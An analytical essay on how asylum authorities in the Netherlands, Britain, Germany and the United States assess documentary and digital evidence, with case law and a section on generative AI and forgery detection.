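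In a tactical examination, the examiner checks whether a document fits its supposed place and date of issue. Forms, laws, stamps and the officials with power to sign change over the years, so the examiner checks whether the form looked like this at the time, whether the issuing office used that stamp in that period, and whether the signatures follow each other in a logical order. The wording matters too, so the Dutch office requires a translation along with the original. Without one, it can judge a document in an unfamiliar script mainly by how it was made.

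Empirical examination looks for patterns across documents the office has collected. The IND's March 2024 brochure *Bureau Documenten* describes a case in which several municipalities had sent in documents with proper security printing. The examiner noticed that the "same official" had supposedly issued them in different cities over half a year, which no single document could have shown, and concluded that somebody had stolen the blank forms and filled them in.

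According to the IND, the examiners use only earlier document examinations and biometric data, including the signature, from the claimant's file. They do not use the interview. This keeps them from the mistake Lord Malcolm criticised in Scotland, where a judge rejected documents because he already doubted their owner. It also makes the office's finding separate evidence, so a decision-maker can weigh it with the interview without counting the same doubt twice.

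### What the office compares a document with

An examiner can recognise a wrong stamp only by knowing the right one. The IND uses three terms for the things an examiner may have to compare a document with:

- A *specimen* is an original example that the government of the country of origin has given to the Dutch government or one of its partners.
- *Reference material* is information about a document that comes from governments. It includes specimens, but also facts about who may sign, how the form is produced and how a citizen obtains one.
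- *Comparison material* consists of other documents of the same type, from the same or another period or region. Known forgeries belong to it as well.

The examiner needs a specimen or equally good information from the issuing government to call a document genuine or false with absolute certainty, unless the document could not possibly exist. One specimen may be enough. Without either, the examiner works from comparison material and can reach only a lower degree of certainty. That degree depends on the size and reliability of the collection, whether it covers the right town and years, how much fraud the office has already found in it, and how hard the document's security features are to copy. It also depends on the type of anomaly, since a changed birth address on a birth certificate carries different weight from a changed document number.

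The staff gather much of this material themselves on missions abroad, often with Danish or Norwegian colleagues. In recent years they have been to Eritrea, Iraq, Nigeria, Pakistan, Sudan and Turkey, among other places, but not to Afghanistan, Iran, Somalia or Syria. The office does know something about Afghan and Syrian documents, since it supplied information to Frontex, the EU's border agency, for manuals on both. But a government that jails its opponents is unlikely to give a Dutch delegation samples of its arrest warrants, so the office will often have the least material on the countries that are most dangerous for claimants.

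### The scale of conclusions

A Declaration of Examination contains separate conclusions on genuineness, on "drawing up and issue", and on content. Genuineness covers only the physical object, meaning the paper or card and its technical features. Drawing up and issue, which corresponds to authenticity in the British rulings, covers whether the right official filled in and signed the document in the proper way. Content corresponds to reliability, and the office usually offers no opinion on it because it cannot establish the facts. The office also avoids the word "authentic" because, according to the November 2024 edition of the IND's *Vakbijlage Bureau Documenten*, people take it to mean both genuine and trustworthy.

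One of the IND's worked examples shows why the conclusions have to be separate. An identity card has every security feature, and its stock is almost certainly genuine. But the office knows that the card's number belongs to one city, while the card names another as the place of issue. The office concludes that no competent authority issued the card, regardless of its quality.

For each conclusion the examiner chooses from the same scale, which runs in both directions, from "genuine" down to "false".

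| Wording | Certainty | What it does and does not assert |
|---|---|---|
| "Genuine" | Absolute | The object is what it appears to be. Somebody may still have filled it in without authority or with untrue information |
| "False" | Absolute | The object is an imitation. The event it describes may still have happened |
| "Falsified" | Absolute | Somebody altered a genuine document. The unaltered parts may be correct |
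| "Fraudulently obtained" | Absolute | Somebody got it by means of false papers or false information |
| "With a probability bordering on certainty (not)" | Almost absolute | As strong a conclusion as the office will usually draw without a specimen |
| "Most probably (not)" | Great | On the negative side, the lowest grade that the office considers worth reporting to the police |
| "Probably (not)" | Fair | The signs point one way, but not strongly enough for a police report |
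| "Very well possible (not)" | Slightly less than "probably" | A weak indication |
| "Possibly (not)" | The lowest | A faint indication |
| "No conclusion" | None | Neither for nor against the document, although the examination was complete |

The office sometimes writes only "positive", because its staff found that the officials who receive the reports do not care which grade of approval a document gets. "Positive" is therefore weaker than "genuine", though a hurried reader could easily miss the difference.

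The grades have no percentages attached, and they describe how probable it is that a document is genuine, which is not the same as a likelihood ratio. Suppose a blurred stamp appears on 40% of forged certificates and 2% of genuine ones, a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of forgery. If one certificate in 20 from that country is forged, the stamp raises the odds of forgery from 1:19 to about even. If half are forged, it raises them from even to 20:1. The same stamp could therefore lead to "possibly not genuine" for one country and "most probably not genuine" for another. The office considers known fraud, so its verdict may already reflect a country's reputation. A decision-maker who then marks the document down because forgery is common there would count that reputation twice.

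### "False" and "no conclusion"

An examiner who writes "false" means that the document differs from a known original or could not exist. The IND's examples of impossible documents are a document dated 1960 in the name of the Republic of Suriname, which did not exist then, and a supposed Second World War document printed on an inkjet printer.

An examiner who writes "no conclusion" makes no such claim. If the report refers to "the lack" of sufficient reliable comparison material, the office had too little to compare the document with. If it refers to "the available comparison material", the office had enough, but the signs were too slight or cancelled each other out. The office reaches no conclusion on the issuance of a document signed by an unknown local official or police officer, because it has no way of knowing what the signature should look like.

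The IND gives the example of a handwritten letter on paper that anyone can buy. It has a signature, a name and a stamp giving the signatory's position, and an internet search confirms that such a person holds that post. The office has no other example of the signature or the stamp, so it draws no conclusion about the letter. The IND's 2024 edition added that the search doesn't help because a forger can find the name online too.

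Plain documents can fail this examination but hardly ever pass it. Another example is a birth certificate printed with toner on white paper, with no security features. Somebody has scratched out the year of birth and written in a new one, without an official's mark approving the change. The office cannot say whether the certificate was originally genuine, but it finds that the authorities "most probably" did not issue it in this state. If nobody had altered it, the verdict would have been "no conclusion", which is the best result an honest claimant with an ordinary certificate from a small town can hope for.

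Officials have not always treated the office's lack of judgement on a document as neutral. Amnesty International's *Bewijsnood* (2020), a study of Dutch cases in which officials disbelieved claimants' nationality, describes an Eritrean girl it calls Helen. She applied for asylum in July 2018, aged 15 and without papers. She answered the questions about her home region correctly, but the authorities and a court held that she might have learned the answers elsewhere. In 2019 she applied again with her original baptism certificate and a school report. The office gave no judgement on whether either was genuine. The IND refused the claim on the grounds that she had brought nothing new, and in December a judge agreed that she had to prove the documents genuine herself.

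By the earlier arithmetic, "no conclusion" has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it should have left the certificate and the school report with the weight they had before the examination. The authorities gave them none. The Luxembourg judges rejected this reasoning 18 months later, in LH's case. By then Helen had got a declaration of nationality from the Eritrean embassy with her mother's help, and the Netherlands had given her a permit. That route is hard to recommend, because Eritreans who ask their embassy for help may have to sign a statement of regret and pay a tax of 2% of their income, often under pressure.

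A finding that a document is genuine does not settle a claim either. Amnesty International also describes a Somali man, "Dalmar", who had travelled on a Tanzanian passport bought from smugglers. The office found his Somali declaration of nationality genuine, and later his Somali passport. The IND concluded that he had both nationalities, although the two passports gave different names and places of birth. It deported him to Tanzania in March 2020, and Tanzania forced him to go on to Somalia.

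### Copies and scans

Most of the technical examination requires the original. A photocopy has no watermark to check and doesn't show where writing was scratched out. The examiner can still consider layout, dates and offices, and sometimes reaches a conclusion from them. Amnesty International found that in practice the value of a copy depended on what other documents the claimant had, such as originals belonging to close relatives.

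Decision-makers can also ask the office for a "quick scan", a limited check of a digital image that must show both sides of every page. The office then either gives a positive recommendation or asks for the original. The IND warns that a quick scan is not equal to a full report, because the examiner cannot use the equipment and the image may have lost quality. For example, somebody may have photographed the document, printed the photograph and scanned the print.

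Official stamps are limited evidence that a document is genuine. Many documents go through legalisation, in which higher authorities certify the signature of a lower one. The clerks who do this rarely have the equipment or training to spot a forgery, and the office regularly sees false legalisations, as well as real ones on false documents. Dutch embassies in most countries have stopped legalising documents to avoid creating false certainty.

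### Who checks the examiners

Dutch law treats the Declaration of Examination as an expert report, so the decision-maker must make sure that the expert worked carefully and that the findings support the conclusions. In February 2020 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court in asylum cases, decided two cases about what this duty requires when the expert and the decision-maker belong to the same organisation. The IND's *Invulling vergewisplicht voor onderzoek van Bureau Documenten* (2022), a notice to staff about the consequences, acknowledges that the IND must check the office's reports more thoroughly. The IND cannot argue that the examination is confidential, because the office is part of the IND.

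Since January 2022 a team of country specialists in the IND has checked every negative report in depth. They may read the underlying material and question the examiner, but they don't repeat the examination. Their letter is normally internal, and the claimant sees it only after contesting the report with reasons. Ordinary decision-makers still read each report as laypeople and judge whether the conclusion is understandable and reasonable. They have to wait for the specialists only if the claimant has contested the report, so some decisions are made before the in-depth check.

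This is better than the situation in 2020, when Amnesty International quoted research by Ralph Severijns on officials' "blind trust" in the office, especially when it called something a forgery. But the specialists work for the same service. They also check only negative reports, so nobody routinely asks whether the office could have reached a conclusion about a document like Helen's school report.

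A claimant can order a counter-examination. The IND's *Contra-expertise n.a.v. onderzoek door bureau Documenten* (2006), an instruction to staff, set out two ways of re-examining the physical document. The claimant's expert could use the equipment at the office in Zwolle with an employee present, or the office could send the document by registered post to a reputable institute at the claimant's expense. For questions about content, the claimant got a colour copy at normal and double size. Claimants could take the copy to their own country's embassy, but the covering letter warned that contact with those authorities might affect the assessment of their asylum claim. The office still keeps the documents it finds fraudulent so that others can examine them.

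Amnesty International reported that claimants get no refund for a counter-examination, cannot always find an expert, and do not know whether the IND will accept the result. The second expert may also be able to examine the ink but not the office's comparison material. The IND gives a typical finding as "The drawing up and issue deviates from the available comparison material", which nobody can dispute without knowing what that material looks like. The office keeps its descriptions short because it has found details from earlier reports in new forgeries. Some of the information is also classified. A court can ask to see the underlying material, but the claimant's own expert has only the short finding to respond to.

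### What the figures can and cannot show

In June 2026, the IND put the office's workload at more than 100,000 documents a year, and it gave a peak of 175,000 for 2024. These totals cover far more than asylum, because municipalities, the police, embassies and the vehicle registration authority also send in documents. They also include documents that passed on the basis of a scan. Neither edition of the appendix gives the proportion of documents that the office found false, the proportion that ended in "no conclusion", or an error rate.

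The nearest Dutch outcome figures come from the border police, who check travel and identity documents at Ter Apel, the village where most claimants register. The Ministerie van Asiel en Migratie's *Beantwoording Kamervragen van de Vaste Kamer commissie voor Asiel en Migratie* (2025), a set of answers to members of parliament, reports about 23,740 such checks in 2024. About 440 of them, or 2%, found a falsified or incorrect document. The ministry also cites a separate count of about 370 false or falsified travel and identity documents that year. It says the figures exclude documents reported as stolen or missing, because nobody could establish whether there had been fraud.

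The 2% covers passports and identity cards, the documents for which examiners have the most specimens. It excludes warrants, party letters and photographs, so it is not the share of all refugee evidence that is forged. It also excludes claimants who had no documents to show. Between 1 January and 22 September 2025, the claimant had no valid travel or identity document in 68% of about 12,600 registered cases.

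The 2% is also the share that examiners found, which depends on how good they are. If they catch half the forgeries, they miss as many as they find. Wrongly rejecting even a small share of genuine documents would also matter, because genuine documents are far more numerous. If examiners wrongly rejected one genuine document in 200, about 117 of the 440 would be genuine, more than a quarter. Measuring either error rate would require testing examiners on a mix of known forgeries and known originals. The European working group of document experts to which the office belongs organises comparative tests between laboratories, but the appendix gives no results. Criminal trials provide little further evidence, because the IND drew up about 60 complaints of migration fraud in 2024 and about ten led to further criminal proceedings.

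A forged passport is also weak evidence about whether a refugee claim is true. UNHCR has long pointed out that refugees may have to travel on false papers because their own government would not let them leave.

### Which checks survive generative AI

The office's best tools are for examining physical objects, and generative models do not help a forger put a watermark in paper or print a card on a press. So for passports, identity cards and certificates on security paper, examiners do much the same job as they did in 2020.

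Facts that only the issuing state and a few examiners know are also fairly safe from AI forgery. A model that has never seen the number series of a country's identity cards can invent a number of the right length, but it is unlikely to match the number to the right city. The same goes for the years in which an official was allowed to sign. The office's secrecy is now more valuable, because anyone can ask a chatbot, in any language, for a detail that has reached the internet. But that secrecy also prevents claimants from properly answering the office's reports.

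Checking the issuing office's records would be even better where it is safe to ask, but the IND noted in 2024 that few countries have a digital population register to consult.

| Type of evidence | What an examiner can test | What a generative model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Passport or card with security features | Material, printing, number, photograph | Little |
| Original certificate on plain paper with an ink stamp | Stamp, signature, inks, alterations, dates | Better wording and layout; the forger still needs a convincing stamp |
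| Newspaper | Printing, and comparison with another copy of the issue | Little for a whole paper, much for a scanned cutting |
| Scan or photograph of a warrant | Layout, dates, names, offices | A great deal, since no physical traces remain |
| Party letter or private letter on plain paper | Signature, if the office has another example | Content that fits the story; the verdict was usually "no conclusion" anyway |

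The last column is an inference from how the checks work. The office has not published tests on synthetic documents, and finding out how well people and detectors recognise them requires experiments.

Plain certificates are the hardest to assess. In many countries a clerk prints them on an ordinary printer, and a forger can do the same. A model can now help the forger avoid errors such as a wrong heading or a reference to a law that had not yet passed. The examiner must then rely on the stamp, the signature and the office's collection of documents. If the office passes a good forgery, it can become comparison material for the next document of its type. This could happen before generative AI, which is why the office considers how reliable its whole collection is, but cheaper forgeries would make it more common. Pattern searches may also find less, because a forger who once sold the same template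 to 50 people can now use a model to word each document differently.

The office could never conclude much about letters on plain paper, so generative AI will not change its verdicts on them. These letters had value as evidence because writing one in the right style took effort from someone who knew the party, the region and the claimant's history. Generative AI removes most of that effort, so a decision-maker who reads "no conclusion" on such a letter in 2026 should give the letter less weight than in 2020, even though the report is no different.

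So far, the Dutch immigration service (IND) has written about AI mainly as a tool for its own work. In *Stand van de Uitvoering 2026* (2026), its annual report to politicians on what hinders that work, it complains that it can't keep up with the pace of AI development. The uses it has in mind are recognising, screening and summarising documents, transcribing interviews and drafting texts.

Insisting on originals is the obvious response to convincing scans, since the office can at least examine originals under a microscope. That is reasonable when a claimant's papers are in a safe country, but it was not reasonable for M.A.'s relatives in Tehran, who were afraid to post theirs.

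## Facebook evidence in a British ruling on Iran

In January 2022, ten months before the release of ChatGPT, Britain's Upper Tribunal warned claimants that a printed Facebook post may be worth very little if they could have produced the account data and did not. A post has no paper original to examine, and the account it came from is the nearest equivalent. The warning is in *XX v The Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2022), a "country guidance" decision, which other immigration judges must follow in Iranian cases unless strong new evidence justifies a different view.

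### A farmer with 2,983 friends

XX, an Iranian Kurd who had never been to school, had worked as a farmer and smuggled goods across the Iraqi border. He said he had fled in October 2017 after distributing leaflets for the PJAK, a Kurdish opposition group, but the first judge thought he had invented this. XX also relied on what he had done since reaching Britain, where he had joined demonstrations outside the Iranian embassy and opened a public Facebook account with posts attacking the Iranian government.

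People can become refugees through things they do abroad, which lawyers call *sur place* activities. A political post can therefore help a claimant because it may show what the claimant believes, and because it may itself create the danger if the persecutor sees it. Even an insincere public post can endanger its author, whereas a forged warrant endangers nobody because the police who supposedly issued it have no record of it.

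The first judge gave little weight to XX's printouts and called his activities "merely opportunistic". She did not believe an illiterate man had set up the account, and she expected him to delete it before he went home. The Upper Tribunal kept her findings about Iran and his motives, but made a new decision on whether his activities in Britain put him at risk.

### What the judges learned about Facebook

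The judges needed to know whether deleting a Facebook account really removes it. Facebook did not answer the agreed questions until the tribunal issued an order. Its Irish company then replied, but said the order did not bind it and called its answers a "one-time goodwill gesture". The company that hosts an account is best placed to confirm what is on it, but claimants can hardly count on its help.

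According to Facebook, a user has 30 days to cancel an account deletion. After that nobody can restore the account, though some data may survive in backups and friends keep the messages they received. Before deleting, the user can download a copy of everything, or only of chosen categories and dates, with the "Download Your Information" tool.

Richard Clayton, a computer scientist who directs the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, explained that Facebook obstructs bulk copying, so outsiders have to target particular accounts. Anyone can read a public account. To read a private one, a spy can send a friend request under an invented name, or steal the password and download everything within minutes. Clayton had received invitations from fake accounts himself. He also cited a 2019 press report about a LinkedIn profile whose photograph was believed to be computer-generated, the closest the quoted evidence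 came to generative AI.

From this and from evidence about Iran, the judges concluded that the Iranian state probably could not watch Facebook accounts on a large scale and was more likely to target people who already interested it. They also concluded that it would probably run a basic internet search on anyone who applied to its London embassy for an emergency travel document.

The judges warned that somebody can easily alter an apparent printout by changing the page's source data. This warning was their own, since the expert evidence they quoted dealt with who can see and copy an account. A web page reaches the reader's computer as a file of code, which the browser turns into a visible page. Ordinary browsers let the reader edit that copy, so anyone can change a name, a date or the number of "likes" on their own screen and print the result in about a minute, without AI. The real page on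 Facebook's servers stays as it was.

The judges therefore advised that printouts "may" have very limited value if the decision-maker has no access to the actual account. The same applies to a few printed photographs from an account whose owner could have downloaded all of it "in a matter of moments". The advice allows exceptions. XX himself never produced his archive, but the judges accepted that his account was real because Clayton had accessed it with his consent and his solicitors, who have professional duties of disclosure, had helped to prepare the evidence.

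### What an archive can and cannot prove

The judges mentioned that a download, unlike a screenshot, contains the user's login locations and full timeline of activity. The timeline matters more. A claimant chooses which posts to print, and the timeline shows whether ten angry posts are typical of the account or sit among three thousand about football. It also shows when the activity began. Years of political posts from before the claimant left home are hard to produce afterwards, though somebody could borrow or buy an old account. Genuine activists will often have such a history and false claimants seldom will, so it has a high likelihood ratio. Accounts opened after arrival in Britain prove much less, because both genuine activists and false claimants have them.

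| Question | Screenshot | Live account, opened by the decision-maker | Downloaded archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the post ever on Facebook? | Uncertain | Yes | Yes, if a reliable person made the download |
| What else did the claimant post, and since when? | Only what the claimant selected | Whatever is still online and visible | A dated record |
| Can strangers see it? | Seldom clear | Yes, on the day of the check | Only partly clear |
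| Did the pictured event happen? | Unknown | Unknown, unless other people posted about it | Unknown |
| Why did the claimant post it? | Unknown | Some clues | More clues |

A Facebook archive consists of ordinary files that someone could edit before handing them over. Most of that risk is removed if a solicitor downloads the archive personally or an official compares it with the live account. Neither check can establish whether a photograph is genuine. If a claimant uploads a synthetic picture of a demonstration on 3 May, the archive will correctly show that it was uploaded on 3 May. The archive also doesn't show who wrote a post. XX, for example, could not read Kurdish, and a friend wrote his Kurdish posts.

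The archive cannot record a motive either, so judges infer it from the pattern of a person's activity. XX collected 2,983 Facebook friends by accepting every request. He first said he had met most of them at demonstrations, then said he had met ten or twenty. He had switched off the translation of Kurdish posts into English, the language he was learning to read. He had travelled hundreds of miles to demonstrations, even during a Covid lockdown, but described no other work for the party. The judges decided he had contrived all his political activity in Britain to support his claim.

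### Real posts and invented ones

XX still won. He had really stood outside the embassy with the PJAK's flag and posed with one of its prominent members. The judges found a real risk that Iranian agents had already singled him out and stored his posts, in which case deleting the account would no longer help. Officials might confront him with highly provocative material on his return, and he would be in danger even if they realised that his posts were insincere. The judges called the evidence "just sufficient". A 1999 case, *Danian*, had already established that a claimant who acts in bad faith can still be a refugee.

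British judges thus treat two kinds of dishonest evidence differently. An invented post, such as an edited screenshot of something that never appeared online, proves neither belief nor danger. A real post by an insincere author doesn't prove belief either, but it may prove danger. Checking the account exposes an invented post but not an insincere one, because the insincere post is authentic.

With generative AI, XX could have made his pictures without travelling to London, but the pictures alone would probably not have won his appeal, because the judges relied on his activities in the "real world" to explain why Iran would have noticed him. A synthetic photograph on a real public account is an intermediate case. Iranian officials who believed the photograph could persecute the account's owner for a protest that never took place. That follows from the reasoning in *XX*, although the judges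 did not have to consider it.

### The appeal of OM

Insincere posts have rarely helped later claimants. The leading example is the Court of Appeal's *OM v SSHD* (2025). OM, another Iranian Kurd, reached Britain in November 2020 and said he had worked for the Komala party. He later added that he had attended 17 demonstrations in Britain, and filed screenshots of Facebook posts, many about those demonstrations.

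The first judge rejected his account of events in Iran. She found no evidence that he had stayed at any demonstration longer than it took to photograph him in the crowd, or that his posts had remained public after he took the screenshots. He had neither protested nor posted since November 2023. She concluded that he had contrived the activity to strengthen his claim.

OM's lawyers argued that this did not settle whether he would be at risk. Earlier guidance describes Iran's approach to Kurdish politics as "hair-trigger", meaning that officials become suspicious easily and are likely to react harshly. Officials would question OM at the airport because he had left illegally. If he told them about the demonstrations, his reasons for attending would hardly matter.

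The Court of Appeal unanimously dismissed the appeal on 5 December 2025. Lady Justice Yip wrote that the parties disagreed only about whether Iran would find out, not about how it would react if it did. The judges followed the rule in *XX* that closing an account in good time removes the risk from its posts, unless the authorities had already been monitoring it. OM could close his account before applying for travel papers. The judges also inferred that he would not volunteer that he had attended protests he did not believe in. They relied on *S v SSHD*, a 2024 decision in which the Court of Appeal had accepted the same reasoning. In another 2024 case, *FA (Iran)*, the court had ordered a fresh decision because the first tribunal had not explained why the man's posts would pose no risk.

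Neither of the lower tribunals in OM's case had clearly addressed what he would say at the airport, so the Court of Appeal drew its own inference. That inference is plausible for a man who went to protests only to be photographed. But it makes his safety depend on hiding his attendance at 17 demonstrations from trained interrogators, and he alone bears the consequences if the judges are wrong. A sincere activist is in a stronger position because, under the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *HJ (Iran)*, which concerned gay men, a claimant who would hide a protected characteristic out of fear of persecution can still be a refugee.

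The judges did not suggest that OM had faked his screenshots. Producing the whole account could have shown that the posts were still online, but the judges reasoned that he could then close it. His motive decided the case, so the judge's view of the claimant mattered as much as it did for Tanveer Ahmed's warrant. Under the two-stage test for claims made since June 2022, doubt about a claimant's sincerity can weaken a claim before anyone considers the risk.

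### Germany reads the phone

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) looks beyond a claimant's Facebook account to the phone itself, but for a narrower purpose than the British judges. German law lets it read the phone to establish identity and nationality. *Handydatenauswertung bei Asylsuchenden* (2021), a complaint by the civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, stresses that this power does not extend to testing the claimant's account of persecution.

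The Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Voraussetzungen der Auswertung digitaler Datenträger im Asylverfahren* (2023), a judgment of the Federal Administrative Court, describes the procedure. In May 2019 an Afghan woman applied for asylum without a passport. Officials told her to hand over her phone and unlock it. They connected it to a special computer in her presence, and returned it after software had extracted the data, which took less than an hour. The software produced a report of the countries she called and messaged most, the languages she used and the countries where her contacts were. According to the Humanistische Union's *Ineffektiv, aber nicht ohne Wirkung*, the evaluation can also cover location data and the countries in which the browser was used. The report went into a "data safe", and an official qualified as a lawyer had to release it before the decision-maker could read it.

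This is harder to fake than a Facebook printout, since a claimant would have to prepare months of calls in the right language. But it shows where somebody's contacts are, and people who flee often have contacts in several countries. The Afghan woman said she had lived in Iran for about ten years. A phone full of Iranian numbers would fit her story, but it would also fit an Iranian pretending to be Afghan.

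Germany's asylum office used to read claimants' phones routinely. It read 11,389 in 2018, according to *Sicherstellung und Auswertung von Smartphones in asyl- und aufenthaltsrechtlichen Verfahren* by Bünger, Gohlke and colleagues, and 576 in 2025, according to *Ergänzende Informationen zur Asylstatistik für das Jahr 2025* (2026), the federal government's reply to questions in parliament. In 2025, 74,089 first-time claimants, 65.4% of the total, had no passport, passport substitute or identity card, so the office read less than one phone for every hundred of them.

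Officials evaluated 324 of the 2025 reports. The members of parliament had asked for the results, but the government gave no breakdown. It said that confirming a claimant's identity is as useful as refuting it. That is reasonable, and a confirming report can help an honest person without papers. But without the counts, nobody outside the office can tell how often the reports confirm a stated origin, contradict it or yield nothing.

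The German government's *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, from November 2023, gives results for two other programs used on claimants without papers. One program estimates dialect from a speech sample. It identified Arabic dialects correctly in about 87% of tests, and in the first half of 2023 its reports supported 81% of claimants and failed to support 19%. If the test result held in practice, about 13 of every 100 truthful speakers would get an unfavourable report, so most of the 19% could be errors. This comparison is rough because the program also covers Dari and Farsi. The other program guesses origin from a name, and 49% of its results gave no usable indication.

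### The 2023 ruling and what followed

The Afghan woman sued, and on 16 February 2023 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for her. The judges held that the legal conditions had to be met when officials asked for the password, and one condition was that no milder means could achieve the purpose. They rejected the office's argument that extracting the data was only a preliminary step and did not yet count as evaluating the phone.

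Officials had milder means of checking who she was. She had submitted an Afghan identity document, a marriage certificate and a certificate from the Afghan embassy in Athens. Officials could also check registers and ask the interpreter whether anything about her speech seemed odd, and the interpreter had noticed nothing unusual. The judges added that the office had apparently never used the phone report to resolve any doubt about her identity.

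The ruling did not ban phone reading. Under the procedure the Bundesregierung described that November, officials still demand the phone of a claimant without a valid passport, but a staff lawyer decides whether they may ask for the password. The government says that interviewing the claimant first is not a milder means, because parliament intended the phone reading to prepare for the interview. Parliament amended the law in February 2024. In June 2025 the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) supported a formal data protection warning to the office and argued that the amended law still breaches EU data protection rules. Other countries have taken up the idea. An Austrian provision lets police copy and evaluate a claimant's devices if the available evidence cannot establish identity (Jusline, *§ 39a BFA-VG Auswertung von Datenträgern*).

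### What honest claimants pay

Decision-makers who cannot trust a picture will reasonably ask for the account or device behind it, and synthetic images give them more reason to ask. Such requests burden truthful claimants as well as false ones. A full Facebook archive can contain private messages, deleted friendships and years of logins. In a British appeal the Home Office would receive it too, and could search it for any date that does not match the interview. The title of Verfassungsblog's *Like Handing My Whole Life Over* (2023), an analysis that welcomed the German ruling as an important victory, describes the experience well.

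The claimant's friends and relatives have not agreed to this disclosure. An archive may identify people still in Iran who liked a post or sent a message, and an order that keeps the claimant's name out of the published decision does not remove theirs from the case file. Facebook's tool can partly address this by exporting the claimant's own posts and login records for a chosen period without the messages. Judges who want to see an account could ask for that first. The claimant could still choose some of what to include, but with much less freedom than with screenshots.

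Some claimants have no data to hand over because their phones were lost or stolen on the journey. Families may share a phone, so its calls and logins belong to several people. A claimant who forgot a password, or whose friend ran the account, may be unable to download anything. Officials worry about concealment and may read such gaps as evidence of it. In the proceedings behind the VG Bayreuth's *Beschluss v. 20.01.2026* (2026), a German authority had ordered a man to surrender his devices without hearing him first, in case he deleted the data.

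Deleted accounts are the hardest case under the British guidance, because closing an account protects its owner but also destroys the evidence after 30 days. A frightened activist who deleted everything before crossing the border, or to protect a brother at home, did what the judges in *XX* thought a sensible person might do, but has only screenshots left. The guidance allows for this, since it discounts printouts where the full data was "readily available". To apply it fairly, a decision-maker has to ask whether the account still existed when the claimant had a chance to download the data. Lawyers can help by advising clients to download their data before they delete anything.

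## An identity card judged by eye in the United States

British judges who distrust a screenshot usually give it little weight and consider the rest of the evidence. In the United States, a claimant can lose the case over a single picture. Gurdev Singh, an Indian citizen, lost his asylum claim after an immigration judge decided that the turban in his photograph looked flat.

### The turban in the photograph

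Singh filed an identification card from the Shiromani Akali Dal (the "Mann party"), a Sikh political party. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Singh v. Bondi* (2025), his photograph on the card appeared three-dimensional "in all respects except for the turban", particularly where the turban crossed over his eyes. The immigration judge concluded that somebody had digitally altered it. The Board of Immigration Appeals called the alteration "so flagrant" that it justified an adverse credibility finding (a formal finding that the judge does not believe the claimant) by itself.

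The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed on 22 May 2025 in a ruling of two and a half pages, without hearing oral argument. Because the judge had disbelieved Singh, his claim could succeed only if his documents proved it on their own, and he had not contested the finding that they were too weak to do so. His wife's and child's claims depended on his and failed with it. A separate application by his wife also failed.

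The appeals judges mention no expert who examined the card and no comparison with other cards from the party. They also do not report what Singh said about the photograph, whether he knew that anyone had altered it, or whether his testimony had other faults. The immigration judge may have addressed some of this in the original decision. But the appeals court, in a ruling that is not a precedent, accepted that the altered card was enough, so on its reasoning the claim failed regardless of these details.

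The judge's observation had some value, because a turban that overlaps the eyes could have been pasted onto a picture of a bareheaded man. But plain cloth lit by a flash casts few shadows, and a small, cheaply printed portrait loses much of its shading. To choose between these explanations, the judge needed to know how often genuine Mann party cards look like Singh's, and a handful of other cards would have helped.

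A genuine card would not have helped Singh much either. In *Singh v. Wilkinson*, a 2021 case about a different man, the claimant's only photographic identification was a Mann party card. The court didn't call it forged, but held that it was not equivalent to a government document. A party card can therefore destroy a claim if the judge rejects it, while adding little even if it is accepted. That is a good reason to leave it out, but American judges may also refuse a claim for lack of corroboration.

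### A premise from a bank fraud trial

The Ninth Circuit relied on *In re O-D-* (1998), in which the Board of Immigration Appeals reasoned that people with legitimate claims do "not usually find it necessary to invent or fabricate documents". O-D- said that he was a member of the Fulani minority in Mauritania and that soldiers had arrested him, held him for four years, made him break rocks and produce charcoal, and then forced him to swim across the river to Senegal. A government forensic laboratory reported that his identity card was a "known counterfeit" and his birth certificate "probably counterfeit". His lawyer called the report "conclusory" but never explained where the papers came from.

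Seven of the twelve Board members dismissed the appeal, holding that an unexplained forgery cast doubt on the entire claim as well as on the man's nationality. His nationality was open to question because the State Department had reported that some Senegalese were posing as Mauritanians with fraudulent papers.

The Board adapted its premise from a jury instruction in a bank fraud trial. The trial judge told jurors that innocent people do not usually need to fabricate an explanation, but that a person might make a false statement for innocent reasons. The Board repeated both points, but its only example of an innocent reason was using false papers to escape persecution. The comparison is also weak because a defendant knows whether his own explanation is true, while a refugee may never have met the person who made a document. The main dissent said that O-D- was illiterate.

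Lory Rosenberg, who wrote that dissent for herself and two colleagues, argued that the laboratory had shown only that the card was false. The report did not contradict O-D-'s account of his tribe, nationality or imprisonment, and the immigration judge had named Mauritania as the country to deport him to. David Holmes and one other member wanted a new hearing, but Holmes thought Rosenberg too forgiving, because O-D- had a lawyer and an entire hearing in which to explain the card and had offered no explanation. This is the best argument for the majority's decision, but it depends on a laboratory finding and an unused chance to explain, and the Ninth Circuit reports neither in Singh's case.

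### Why the appeals court did not look for itself

The REAL ID Act of 2005 allows an immigration judge to hold against a claimant their demeanour, lack of candour, an implausible account, inconsistencies between their statements or with other evidence, and any inaccuracy or falsehood. A falsehood no longer has to go "to the heart of the applicant's claim", as some appeals courts had required. The judge must consider "the totality of the circumstances", and claimants are not initially presumed credible.

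Appeals courts then review the judge's finding for "substantial evidence", which means the finding stands unless the record would compel any reasonable decision-maker to reach the opposite conclusion. The Ninth Circuit therefore decided only that Singh had cited nothing that compelled the conclusion that his card was unaltered, without deciding whether it was. A claimant can hardly meet that test without an expert's report, and has to file the report before the immigration judge decides, because the Board does not consider new evidence on appeal.

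In a case like Singh's, the judge infers a forgery from the card's appearance, dishonesty from the forgery, and a false story from the dishonesty. If each inference has a 70% chance of being right when the one before it is, all three are right only about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). The story might be false for other reasons, but the judge would have to find them. An appeals court that asks only whether a reasonable person could have made each inference misses how much doubt the three create together.

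### A misspelled Nigeria

In *Matter of O-M-O-* (2021), the Board of Immigration Appeals set out when a judge may find a document fake by eye. A Nigerian man with American convictions for fraud and identity theft said that Nigeria's secret service had mistreated him because of his activism. He filed a "wanted" flier from the "Nageia Police Authority", with the text and signature printed over the seal. He also filed a letter dated December 2009 from Oyo State's Commissioner for Education. The government used the state's website and a newspaper to show that its signer did not become commissioner until 11 months later.

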